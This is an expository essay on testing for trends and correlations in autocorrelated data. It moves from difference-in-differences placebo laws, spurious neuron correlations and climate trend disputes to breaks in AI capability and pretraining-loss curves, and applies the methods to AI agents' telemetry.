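Economists often study the effect of a law by comparing American states that passed it with states that did not. They take the change in an outcome such as wages in the states that passed the law, then subtract the change over the same years in the other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, would also suit a company that gives a new model to half its agents. If grades rise by 0.05 for agents with the new model and by 0.03 for the rest, the estimated effect is 0.02.

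In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) tested the method on fictitious laws. They used survey data on the weekly earnings of about 540,000 women in 50 states from 1979 to 1999. They randomly chose 25 states and a year between 1985 and 1995, then estimated the effect of a fictitious law passed in those states that year. They repeated this at least 200 times.

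The ordinary test found an effect significant at the 5% level 67.5% of the time, partly because the women were grouped by state and year. Each group had about 500 women, and at that size even a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 6. When Bertrand and colleagues allowed for correlation among women in the same state and year, the rate fell to 44%.

The rest came from autocorrelation. A state with high wages one year, relative to its own average and the national trend, tended to have high wages the next. The law was autocorrelated too, because it stayed in force once passed. As in Bartlett's formula for correlations, the increase in false positives depends on the product of the two autocorrelations. Bertrand and colleagues confirmed this by inventing laws that were in force only in ten randomly chosen years. Whether such a law applied one year did not predict whether it applied the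 next, and the false positive rate was 5%.

The false-positive rate rose with the length of the record, from 8% with five years of data to 15% with seven and 49% with all 21. The 49% figure and those in the table below come from a version of the experiment that also drew the states at random. The false effects also looked believable, averaging about 2% of earnings, which would be a respectable effect for a real policy.

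Bertrand and colleagues surveyed 92 papers that used difference-in-differences and found a potential autocorrelation problem in 65. Researchers had attempted a correction in only five of those.

Four of the five had estimated a simple autoregressive pattern and adjusted for it. In the experiment with invented laws, this adjustment still left a false positive rate of 24%. One reason is that estimated autocorrelations are too low in short series. Another is that the dependence in wages faded more slowly than it would in an AR(1) series.

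Other corrections did better, but most of them needed many states.

| Correction | False positives, 50 states | 20 states | 10 states | 6 states | 2% effect detected, 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 39% | 44% | 38% | 66% |
| Block bootstrap over states | 6.5% | 13% | 22.5% | 43.5% | 26% |
| Common pattern for all states | 5.5% | 8% | 10.5% | 15.3% | 24% |
| Clustering by state | 6.3% | 5.8% | 8% | 11.5% | 27% |
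| One average before, one after | 5.3% | 5% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 16% |

The block bootstrap redraws whole states at random, keeping each state's years together, and repeats the regression on each new sample. The "common pattern" method uses all the states to estimate the correlation between each pair of years, assuming that this correlation is the same in every state.

Clustering makes no such assumption. For each state, it multiplies x by the residual in each year, adds up the products, and squares the total. Errors that persist within a state therefore build up in the total instead of being treated as separate pieces of evidence. But each state supplies only one squared total, so with six states the standard error is calculated from only six numbers.

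Averaging, which reduces each state's history to one mean before the law and one after it, is the crudest correction and the only one that still worked with six states. But it has low statistical power. With ten states, it detected a real 2% effect only 6.5% of the time, barely more often than it reported an effect when there was none.

A company with 50 agents could cluster its standard errors by agent. With only six, it would be safer to average each agent's grades before and after the change, although this would detect only large effects. Neither method helps an agent that has only its own record, because that record is a single group.

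### Invented deployment dates

In a working-paper version of their study, Bertrand and colleagues also suggested using placebo laws to test a real law's effect, by comparing its estimated effect with the distribution of effects estimated for the placebo laws. They reported that this works well whatever the sample size. A single agent can make the same comparison using placebo dates in its own records.

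Say that an agent has 120 days of grades and switched to a new model on day 80. Its average grade was 0.05 higher in the 14 days from the switch than in the 14 days before. A placebo test takes four steps:

1. List every other date with 14 days of data before it and 14 days from it onwards, leaving out any window that includes the real switch. There are 66 of these.
2. Calculate the change in average grade at each date, as if a new model had arrived that day.
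3. Count the fake dates with a change of at least 0.05 in either direction.
4. Add one to this count and to the number of dates, to include the real switch, and divide.

If 20 fake dates show a change that large, the p-value is 21/67, or 0.31. Grades in this record often move by 0.05 within a month for no special reason, so the agent has little evidence that the new model helped.

The placebo test needs no formula for autocorrelation, because the fake dates come from the same record, which already contains it. But the record must be long enough. The 28-day windows for neighbouring dates share nearly all their data, and only three windows in this example fit without overlapping. Even if no fake date matched the real change, the evidence would be much weaker than 1 in 67 implies.

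It also assumes that the real date was effectively random. But engineers may switch models because the last two weeks went badly, and grades often recover after a bad spell even if no one intervenes. In that case, the fake dates should also follow bad spells.

Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, compared 13 methods, including several recent ones, by running more than 134,000 placebo studies on state-level data such as unemployment and house prices. Each study estimated the effect of an invented event, such as one in Nebraska in October 1998. No method was best in every case, and the choice of state mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Estimates were steadier for large, diverse states such as Texas than for unusual ones such as Nevada, probably because the other states provided a better comparison. An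 agent that does unusual work may likewise have no good comparison among a company's other agents, and a placebo test on its own record would show how much its estimates vary.

### Mouse neurons and the price of Bitcoin

Neuroscientists look for neurons whose activity follows something the animal sees or does. Both the activity and the behaviour often drift during a recording. To show how misleading this drift can be, *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) took public recordings of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice and correlated each neuron's firing rate with the minute-by-minute price of Bitcoin at the time.

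The ordinary test found a significant correlation in 70.5% of the neurons. For Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, the figure was 68.8%. A series of independent random numbers correlated significantly with only 4.9% of the neurons, about the share expected by chance.

After a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests, 34.7% of neurons still correlated with Bitcoin. Meijer describes this as well above the expected 5%, but that understates the problem, because with valid p-values the chance of even one false positive among all 40,010 neurons would have been at most 5%.

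A permutation test, which shuffles the prices and so removes their slow movements, still left 41.5% of neurons significant. When Meijer filtered those movements out of the real prices, the share dropped sharply.

Two methods did work, both from the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020), he argues that two time series are correlated only if the relation holds across repeats of the whole experiment. A match within one recording counts as one observation, however long the recording is. Researchers should therefore compare that match with the matches they get by pairing one series with data from other recordings, or with data from the same recording shifted in time.

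### Swapping sessions

Harris's session permutation test compares each recording of the brain with behaviour from other recordings. In agent telemetry, the equivalent of a recording is a long stretch of one agent's record. Take eight agents, each with a month of daily grades and memory sizes:

1. Correlate each agent's grades with its own memory sizes, and add up the eight correlations.
2. Match each agent's grades with the memory sizes of an agent chosen at random, using every series once, and add up the correlations again.
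3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of sums at least as large as the one from step 1.

If all eight memory files grow and all eight grades rise, every correlation will be high. But an agent's grades will correlate no more strongly with its own memory file than with another agent's, so the test will not show a relation.

There are 40,320 ways to match eight agents. With only four agents there are 24 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.042. Harris recommends at least five recordings.

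The test assumes that the records are independent and come from the same conditions. Agents with different kinds of customers can break this assumption. If some agents have hard tasks that also require long notes, their memory sizes will match their own grades better than another agent's memory sizes would, even if memory has no effect on grades. Harris warns of a similar case in which the recording equipment and the animal's performance both get worse from one session to the next.

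Meijer used a version that suits a single agent. He left each neuron's activity unchanged and correlated it with 1,000 stretches of price data from other times in 2019 and 2020. A neuron counted as significant only if it correlated more strongly with the true price series than with nearly all of these substitutes. This reduced the share of significant neurons to 5.6%, and a false discovery rate correction then reduced it to 0.07%.

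An agent that thinks its tool errors lower its grades could compare its own error series with those of a few hundred other agents in the same way. It should prefer agents on other servers, because the errors of agents that share its outages will also track its grades, and the test may then miss a real relation.

### Shifted copies of the same series

An analyst with only one record can shift one column in time relative to the other. If slow replies cause errors, errors should correlate more strongly with delays on the same day than with delays a week earlier or later.

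*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, by Harris (2020), turns this into a test with a guaranteed false positive rate. For an agent with 90 days of hourly delays and errors, it would work like this:

1. Take the errors from the middle 52 days.
2. Correlate them with the delays from the same 52 days.
3. Move the window of delays by one day at a time, up to 19 days earlier and 19 days later, and correlate again. This gives 39 correlations, including the real one.
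4. Report a relation at the 5% level only if the real correlation is the largest of all.

Harris proves that if the delays are stationary and unrelated to the errors, the real correlation has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The chance can't be assumed to be 1 in 39, because neighbouring shifts give similar results. If the window kept shifting for ever, at most one of any 20 consecutive shifts could have a correlation larger than all others within 19 steps, because any two of the 20 are within 19 steps of each other. Under Harris's conditions, each of the 20 positions is equally likely to be such a peak, so the chance for any one position, including the real one, is at most 1/20.

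The guarantee holds for any measure of association, provided one of the two columns is stationary. Shifting by whole days keeps the hours of the day lined up. With hourly shifts, a daily cycle in both columns could make the association at the real alignment look unusually strong even if nothing else connects them.

Meijer found that 4.2% of neurons were significant with a shift test. Harris simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and unrelated behaviour. The strict version of the shift test gave false positives in under 3% of runs, while the ordinary regression test gave one in every run. When there was a real relation, the shift test found it in 89% to 100% of runs.

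A circular shift uses the whole record, which makes it appealing when the record is short. The analyst moves the last few days of a column to the front and correlates again, for every possible number of days. With 30 days of telemetry there are 30 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/30. The method assumes that the end of the series joins smoothly onto its beginning. An error rate that fell from 8% to 2% during the month would jump from 2% back to 8% partway through each shifted copy. The copies would then look less like a real record and correlate more weakly with the other column, making the real correlation seem exceptional. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts gave far more false positives than linear shifts.

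### Phase-randomized surrogates

An analyst can also build an artificial series from scratch. Any series of n readings is a sum of waves:

xₜ = mean + Σ Aₖ cos(2πkt/n + φₖ)

The amplitude Aₖ is the size of the wave that completes k cycles over the record, and the phase φₖ sets where its peaks fall. A Fourier transform calculates both from the data. To make a surrogate series, the analyst keeps every amplitude, draws new phases at random between 0 and 2π, and adds the waves up again. The slow waves keep their size, so the surrogate drifts roughly as much as the original, but its peaks fall at different times. The analyst then correlates each of a thousand surrogates of reply delay with the real error series to find how large a correlation to expect by chance.

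The method assumes that the series is stationary and resembles smoothed random noise. Reply delays that hover around a steady level may meet these assumptions, but error counts that stay at zero for days and then jump to 40 do not. Randomizing the phases of such a series spreads the burst over the whole record and can produce negative counts.

The analyst should also remove any daily cycle first, because in a surrogate the daily peak lands at a random hour.

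Phase randomization works worst on records that drift. Each surrogate is a sum of waves that all complete a whole number of cycles, so it always ends close to where it began, whereas a real record that rises all month ends well above its starting point. Harris found that phase randomization gave many more false positives than linear shifts on drifting series.

### Block bootstrap

Shifts and surrogates test whether two columns are related at all. To put a margin of error around an average or a correlation, an analyst can resample blocks of the record. White's Reality Check did this to judge the winner of a search, and the same idea works for a single estimate:

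1. Choose a block length, such as five days.
2. Draw blocks of five consecutive days at random from the record, allowing repeats, until there are as many days as in the original. Keep all the columns for each day together.
3. Calculate the estimate on this artificial record.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

This assumes that the series is stationary and that readings more than a block apart are nearly independent. The analyst must still choose a block length, just as Newey-West requires choosing a window. For an average, seven-hour blocks give almost the same standard error as a seven-hour lag window, so they would be just as misleading for the delays with an autocorrelation of 0.9.

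Longer blocks solve that problem, but a record contains fewer of them. A 90-day record has only 18 separate five-day blocks, and the bootstrap over states was unreliable even with 20 groups. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* warns that the bootstrap looks simple but can fail, and advises researchers to avoid methods whose failures they don't understand.

Another popular safeguard is to fit a model on part of the record and test it on the rest. Harris found that this gave little protection when series drift. When he chose the test points at random, unrelated neurons appeared to predict behaviour in every simulation. Predicting only later trials from earlier ones reduced this to 1% of simulations for behaviour that switched between two states, but only to 61% for behaviour that drifted, since two series that happen to rise together in the earlier trials may well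 keep rising together in the later ones.

### Redrawing a random assignment

The most reliable method in Harris's comparison requires the experimenter to plan ahead and set one of the two series at random. The analyst can then generate as many alternative versions of that series as needed. Harris calls these versions pseudosessions.

The Transmitter describes an experiment in which images appear mostly on the left for about 100 trials, then mostly on the right. If the equipment loses a neuron's signal after the first 100 trials, the neuron's activity will seem to depend on the side. Similarly, if an agent used one prompt for its first 100 sessions and another for the next 100, and a search tool broke in between, the agent would mistake the effect of the broken tool for an effect of the prompt.

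With pseudosessions, the agent would choose the prompt by a random rule, such as a coin toss each morning. After 30 days, it would calculate the difference in average grade between the two prompts. It would then simulate the 30 tosses a thousand times and recalculate the difference for each simulated schedule, leaving the grades unchanged. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the agent has good evidence that the prompt raised its grades.

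The p-value remains valid even if the grades drift, cluster or jump when a tool breaks, because the coin tosses were independent of those changes. The agent must simulate the rule it actually used. If it tossed the coin once a week, the simulated schedules must also change at most once a week, and 30 days would contain too few tosses to show much.

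## Trends and turning points in climate records and AI progress curves, 2000 to 2026

An AI agent can randomly choose which prompt to use each day, but climate scientists have only one planet to study, and its greenhouse gas levels were not randomly assigned. They have debated for decades when a single autocorrelated temperature record shows a trend and how to tell that the trend has changed. AI researchers now ask the same questions about AI progress curves, with far fewer data points.

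### A trend test for autocorrelated data

Santer and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences in layer-average atmospheric temperature time series*, described a correction that many climate researchers adopted. The analyst first fits a straight line to n temperature readings, which gives a slope b and residuals eₜ, and then takes four steps:

1. Calculate the lag-1 autocorrelation r₁ of the residuals.
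2. Calculate the effective sample size, nₑ = n(1 − r₁)/(1 + r₁).
3. Calculate the standard error of the slope, √[Σeₜ²/(nₑ − 2)] / √Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ is the middle of the period.
4. Divide b by this standard error and compare the result with the t threshold for nₑ − 2 degrees of freedom.

The ordinary test uses n instead of nₑ in the last two steps.

The formula in step 2 is the one for the mean of an AR(1) series. It also works for a trend because Bartlett's formula multiplies the autocorrelations of two series. One of them is time, whose autocorrelation is practically 1, so the product is approximately the autocorrelation of the residuals.

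Correcting for autocorrelation makes a large difference to satellite temperature trends. From 1979 to 1999, the lower atmosphere over the tropics warmed by about 0.17°C per decade in the record kept by the company Remote Sensing Systems. The 252 monthly residuals had an autocorrelation of about 0.88, because an El Niño lasts for many months, so they were equivalent to only about 16 independent observations. The correction increases the standard error by a factor of √(250/14), or about 4.2, and reduces t from about 5.3 to 1.3. With 14 degrees of freedom, t must exceed 2.14 to be significant at the 5% level, so the warming trend over these 21 years was not statistically significant.

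The method is still somewhat too lenient for short records, because they give estimates of r₁ that are too low. It also assumes that the autocorrelations fade as they do in an AR(1) series.

Santer and colleagues also compared the trends in two records of the same region by subtracting one record from the other and testing the trend in the difference. An El Niño raises the temperatures in both records, so its effect mostly cancels out and the test can detect a much smaller disagreement between the trends. An agent can use the same test on two graders that score the same sessions, because a run of hard tasks lowers both sets of grades.

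### The dispute over tropical temperatures

Climate models predict that the tropical atmosphere warms faster a few kilometres up than at the surface. In *A comparison of tropical temperature trends with model predictions*, Douglass and colleagues (2007) compared the trends in 22 models with satellite and balloon data and concluded that the models were wrong.

Their test counted an observed trend as inconsistent with the models if it was more than two standard errors from the models' average trend. They calculated the standard error as σ/√(N − 1), where σ is the spread of the models' trends and N is the number of models.

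That margin describes how precisely the models' average is known, not how far a single climate may lie from it. El Niños occur at different times in each simulation and push its two-decade trend up or down, and the real climate is also only one sequence of such events. Similarly, an agent's mean grade over 400 sessions may be known to within 0.02, but it wouldn't be abnormal for its next session to score 0.1 above the mean.

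Suppose the models are perfect, so that the real trend is one more draw from the same distribution as theirs. With 22 models, the margin is 2σ/√21, or 0.44σ. The gap between the real trend and the models' average is typically about 1.02σ, so the test would wrongly reject the models about 67% of the time. With 100 perfect models, it would do so about 84% of the time. Most of the individual models would also fail the test.

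Santer and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, identified this error and a second one, which was that Douglass and colleagues had ignored the uncertainty in the observed trend. The corrected statistic is

d = (bₘ − bₒ) / √(sₘ²/N + sₒ²)

where bₘ is the models' average trend, sₘ is their spread, and bₒ and sₒ are the observed trend and its standard error, adjusted for autocorrelation. For 19 models, bₘ was 0.215°C per decade and sₘ was 0.092.

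| Satellite record | Observed trend (°C per decade) | Adjusted standard error | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Sensing Systems | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.37 |
| University of Alabama in Huntsville | 0.060 | 0.138 | 1.11 |

Neither value is close to 2, so the claimed contradiction disappeared. But the observed trends were so uncertain that models with twice the true warming might also have passed.

McKitrick, McIntyre and Herman (2010), in *Panel and multivariate methods for tests of trend equivalence in climate data series*, extended the comparison to 2009, allowed for autocorrelation, and found that modeled warming was two to four times as fast as observed warming, a statistically significant difference. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged with medium confidence that models overestimate warming in the upper tropical troposphere by at least 0.1°C per decade. Douglass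 and colleagues had therefore used an invalid test to support a conclusion that was partly right. An overseer who finds such an error in an agent's report should withdraw the p-value but treat the hypothesis as unresolved.

### Long memory and physical limits on noise

In *Nature's style: Naturally trendy*, Cohn and Lins (2005) objected to the AR(1) assumption itself. They used models with long memory, such as Mandelbrot's fractional noises, whose autocorrelations fade very slowly. The parameter H, which describes the persistence, is 0.5 for independent data and approaches 1 for the most persistent stationary noise.

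In a record of n years, the standard error of a trend shrinks in proportion to n^(−1.5) if the noise is independent or AR(1), but only in proportion to n^(H − 2) if the noise has long memory, where H is the Hurst exponent. A record ten times as long cuts the standard error by a factor of about 32 in the first case, but only about 13 in the second if H is 0.9. With long memory, slow natural swings can therefore look like trends even in a very long record.

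When Cohn and Lins allowed for long-term persistence in Northern Hemisphere temperatures since the mid-nineteenth century, the p-value of the warming trend rose from nearly zero to about 0.07. They suggested that statistical significance might be meaningless for poorly understood systems.

One weakness of this argument is that it estimates H from a record that includes the warming. A trend caused by greenhouse gases raises the correlation between years, even those far apart, and so raises the estimated persistence. The higher estimate then makes the trend look natural. Mann (2011), in *On long range dependence in global surface temperature series*, showed that a simple model with short memory produces apparent long memory once it includes the effects of volcanoes, the sun and greenhouse gases.

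Temperature records from before the industrial era reduce the circularity. In *Long-term persistence in climate and the detection problem*, Rybski and colleagues (2006) estimated the persistence in six reconstructions of earlier temperatures. They accepted that the persistence was long-term and still concluded that natural factors alone were very unlikely to explain the recent warming.

Statistics on one temperature series can't distinguish a long natural swing from a forced trend, but other physical measurements can. If the surface had warmed through an internal swing, the heat would probably have come from the oceans, yet the oceans gained heat over the same decades. The upper atmosphere also cooled while the lower atmosphere warmed, as one expects from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun.

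An engineer can constrain the noise model for an agent by running a frozen copy of it on a fixed set of tasks for a month, much as climate scientists run models with constant greenhouse gas levels. The results would show how much the grades vary when the agent doesn't change.

Persistent noise was also central to the 2005 dispute over the "hockey stick", a reconstruction of the past thousand years of temperatures from tree rings and other proxies. In *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, McIntyre and McKitrick (2005) applied one step of the original method to artificial red noise (noise with strong positive autocorrelation). The step nearly always produced a hockey stick, because it measured deviations from the twentieth-century average and so favoured series whose twentieth-century values differed from their earlier ones. Choosing proxies because they correlate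 with recent temperatures has a similar effect. The criticism of this step was correct, but Wahl and Ammann (2007) found that fixing it changed the final reconstruction only slightly. Later reconstructions using other methods, including seven compared by the PAGES 2k Consortium in 2019, also show exceptional recent warming.

### The supposed pause after 1998

A very strong El Niño made 1998 the hottest year on record at the time. For more than a decade afterwards, critics and some climate scientists said that global warming had paused or slowed since then.

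The usual test for a trend assumes that the analyst chose the start date without looking at the temperatures, but people chose 1998 because it was hot. A line that starts at a peak is likely to slope less than the long-term trend, even if the underlying rate of warming has not changed.

The simplest version of this problem, a shift in the average of independent observations, has a standard correction. In 1993 the economist Donald Andrews published thresholds for an analyst who tests every date in the middle 70% of a record and keeps the one with the strongest evidence of a shift. The t-statistic must reach almost 3. With the usual threshold of 1.96, the analyst would find a false shift roughly 40% of the time. A search for changes in slope needs different thresholds, and autocorrelation raises the error rate further.

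Many accounts also confused the null hypothesis of no warming with that of no change in the warming rate. "No significant warming since 1998" means that the data do not rule out a trend of zero, but evidence of a slowdown requires a trend significantly below the earlier one. Short records often show no significant warming even when warming continues. Suppose yearly temperatures scatter by 0.1°C around a trend of 0.17°C per decade, with an autocorrelation of 0.3. Fifteen years of data are then equivalent to about 8 independent observations, and a slope must reach about 0.21°C per decade to be significant. Steady warming of 0.17°C per decade would fall short of that threshold more often than not.

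Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, compared recent temperature variations with those expected from the trend and variability between the 1970s and 2000. They found no significant slowdown after 1998 and no evidence of acceleration in the three consecutive record years from 2014 to 2016. Steady warming plus short-term noise could account for both the apparent slowdown and the record years.

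They also criticized the use of trend lines that don't meet. An analyst who fits separate lines before and after 1998 often finds a gap between the end of the first and the start of the second. The second line may be flatter only because the fit treats that gap as a sudden rise in temperature. Requiring the lines to meet removes most of the apparent pause in warming.

Change-point methods estimate the number and dates of turning points from the data. *Change points of global temperature* (Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell, 2015) used a Bayesian version that fits connected straight lines, and found changes in the warming rate around 1912, 1940 and 1970 but no later changes.

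Fyfe and colleagues (2016), in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, defended the term "slowdown" because conditions in the Pacific had held down surface temperatures for some years and models had on average predicted faster warming. Both facts are compatible with an unchanged long-term trend. An agent's grades may likewise stall for two weeks because its search tool is slow, and the cause is worth knowing even if no change-point test would detect the stall.

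### The dispute over recent acceleration

After the record heat of 2023, researchers debated whether warming had sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, applied change-point models with autocorrelated noise to four temperature records from 1850 to 2023. They found no change in the warming rate after the 1970s in most of the records. They also calculated that the rate would have to increase by at least 55% for their method to detect the change. Warming could therefore have accelerated by 40% without producing a significant result.

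Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, tried to detect a smaller change by reducing the noise. They subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation from the temperature data. In the adjusted data, the warming rate rose from just under 0.2°C per decade between 1970 and 2015 to about 0.35°C per decade in the last ten years, and the acceleration was significant in all five records they used. Both had rejected a pause and an acceleration in 2017, and accepting an acceleration now is reasonable given nine more years of data and less noise.

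Their result depends on how accurately they subtracted the effect of El Niño. An El Niño index may not capture the full effect on temperature, and each El Niño is different. If the index missed some of the warmth of 2023 and 2024, the method would count that warmth as part of the trend. Those years are at the end of the record, where they have the most influence on a recent slope.

Other evidence supports a smaller acceleration. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) puts human-caused warming at about 0.27°C per decade for 2015 to 2024. There is also a plausible mechanism, since China's power stations and the world's ships have sharply cut their emissions of sulphur, which forms sulphate particles that reflect sunlight.

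The evidence now favours some acceleration in warming, though its size is less certain than Foster and Rahmstorf's headline figure suggests. Beaulieu and colleagues addressed the harder question of whether the temperature record alone shows a change, without using physics or an El Niño index.

### Breaks in AI capability scores

Climate researchers have more than 170 years of global temperatures, while AI researchers usually have data on a few dozen models from a few years. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is a careful attempt to find breaks in such data. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. One of the measures was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale.

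One candidate was a line with an optional break. The analysts decided whether to include the break with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which for a fitted curve is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted parameters. The curve with the lowest BIC wins. A break adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope, so it must improve the fit enough to pay a penalty of 2 ln n. With 13 data points, it has to cut the squared residuals by about a third. The formula assumes independent errors, so autocorrelation makes it accept too many breaks.

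Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier data, predicting the next six months, and repeating this as the record grew. It then checked whether dropping one observation would change which curve came out best. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The best description used one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. Epoch AI also calls its check on dropping observations approximate rather than a formal test.

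Some versions of the data had a value for every day, made by carrying forward the best score so far or drawing a line between record scores. This turns perhaps 20 models into hundreds of rows without adding information. For these versions, Epoch AI rightly dropped blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

A break in a combined series may also come from a change in who leads. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) separated the ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The industry's best score seemed to speed up in 2024 because OpenAI held the lead at the time.

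The cause of Anthropic's break is disputed. METR's assessment of the company found progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. nostalgebraist instead suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Both explanations predict a break at about the same date, so a change-point test can't distinguish between them.

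The shape of the break is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted quite well. The shape affects forecasts because only a steeper slope keeps widening the gap from the earlier trend.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

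The most striking AI trend break of 2026 is in pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures its prediction errors. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

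In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

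Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight segments with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They plotted an unreleased internal model but left it out of the fit.

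Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. This difference matters for proposals like Pachocki's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as an agreement among companies not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measures, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

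The break date, like the choice of 1998, comes from the same data as the slopes, so an ordinary significance test on the change in slope would be invalid. There are also only 13 models, and fitting a line with a free break requires estimating at least four parameters. If neighbouring residuals had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the formula used by Santer and colleagues would reduce the 13 models to about 4 effective observations, leaving none to estimate the noise.

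Even 13 may be too many, because models that share a pretraining run are not separate observations of progress in pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The steep segment covers only about nine months of releases and could reflect two or three large training runs.

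METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. This range reflects the choice of curve and is not a confidence interval. The ratio varies so much partly because the early slope is close to zero. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, an early slope of 0.016 gives a ratio of about ten, and one of 0.039 gives a ratio of four.

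The early slope is also a poor summary of the early data. Loss fell by about 0.08 between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), slightly more than the first segment's total decline of about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The record looks more like a fall, a long plateau and another fall than a slow line followed by a fast one.

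### Measurement problems and the verdict on the break

Part of the plateau may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and a model's loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95 even if it predicted the code equally well. An uncorrected change of that size could hide most of a real improvement and make the later fall look more sudden.

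Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts. A small test set makes each model's loss a less precise estimate of its loss on code in general, but every model predicts the same text, so much of that error cancels in comparisons between models. A change in training data would be harder to rule out. If newer models were trained on more code like OpenAI's own, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on other text.

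The chart plots models by release date, so a company that shortens the delay between training and release will appear to progress faster. If the nine months of releases represented twelve months of training, the later slope would be about 0.117 instead of 0.156. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used in training, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

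Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a partial check on OpenAI's because it uses different test data. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A fault in OpenAI's test set is therefore less likely to explain the whole break. The comparison also suggests that much of the factor of seven comes from how unusually flat OpenAI's loss was before the break.

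Neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching break in capability scores in early 2026. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that gains in this skill can raise scores with little change in loss. Kaplan likewise found that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss. A break in one measure therefore need not appear in the other, but analysts can't use the capability scores to confirm the break in loss.

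The evidence for a rapid fall remains strong despite these objections. The fitted decline between February and November 2026 is about 0.12, more than in the previous three years combined, and every ratio in METR's range is at least four. Choosing the most dramatic break date could exaggerate a fall of that size but could hardly create it, because repeated tests on the same text don't scatter the way yearly temperatures do.

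The data do not establish that OpenAI has moved to a lasting new rate. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) proposes that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It fits the fall, plateau and fall at least as well as a permanent change of slope does, and it predicts that progress will slow once the backlog is used up. The predictions of the two accounts should differ clearly by late 2027, since a lasting new rate implies a further drop of about 0.16 within a year, and a return to the old rate implies a drop of about 0.02.

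## An autonomous agent studies its own sessions, March to May 2026

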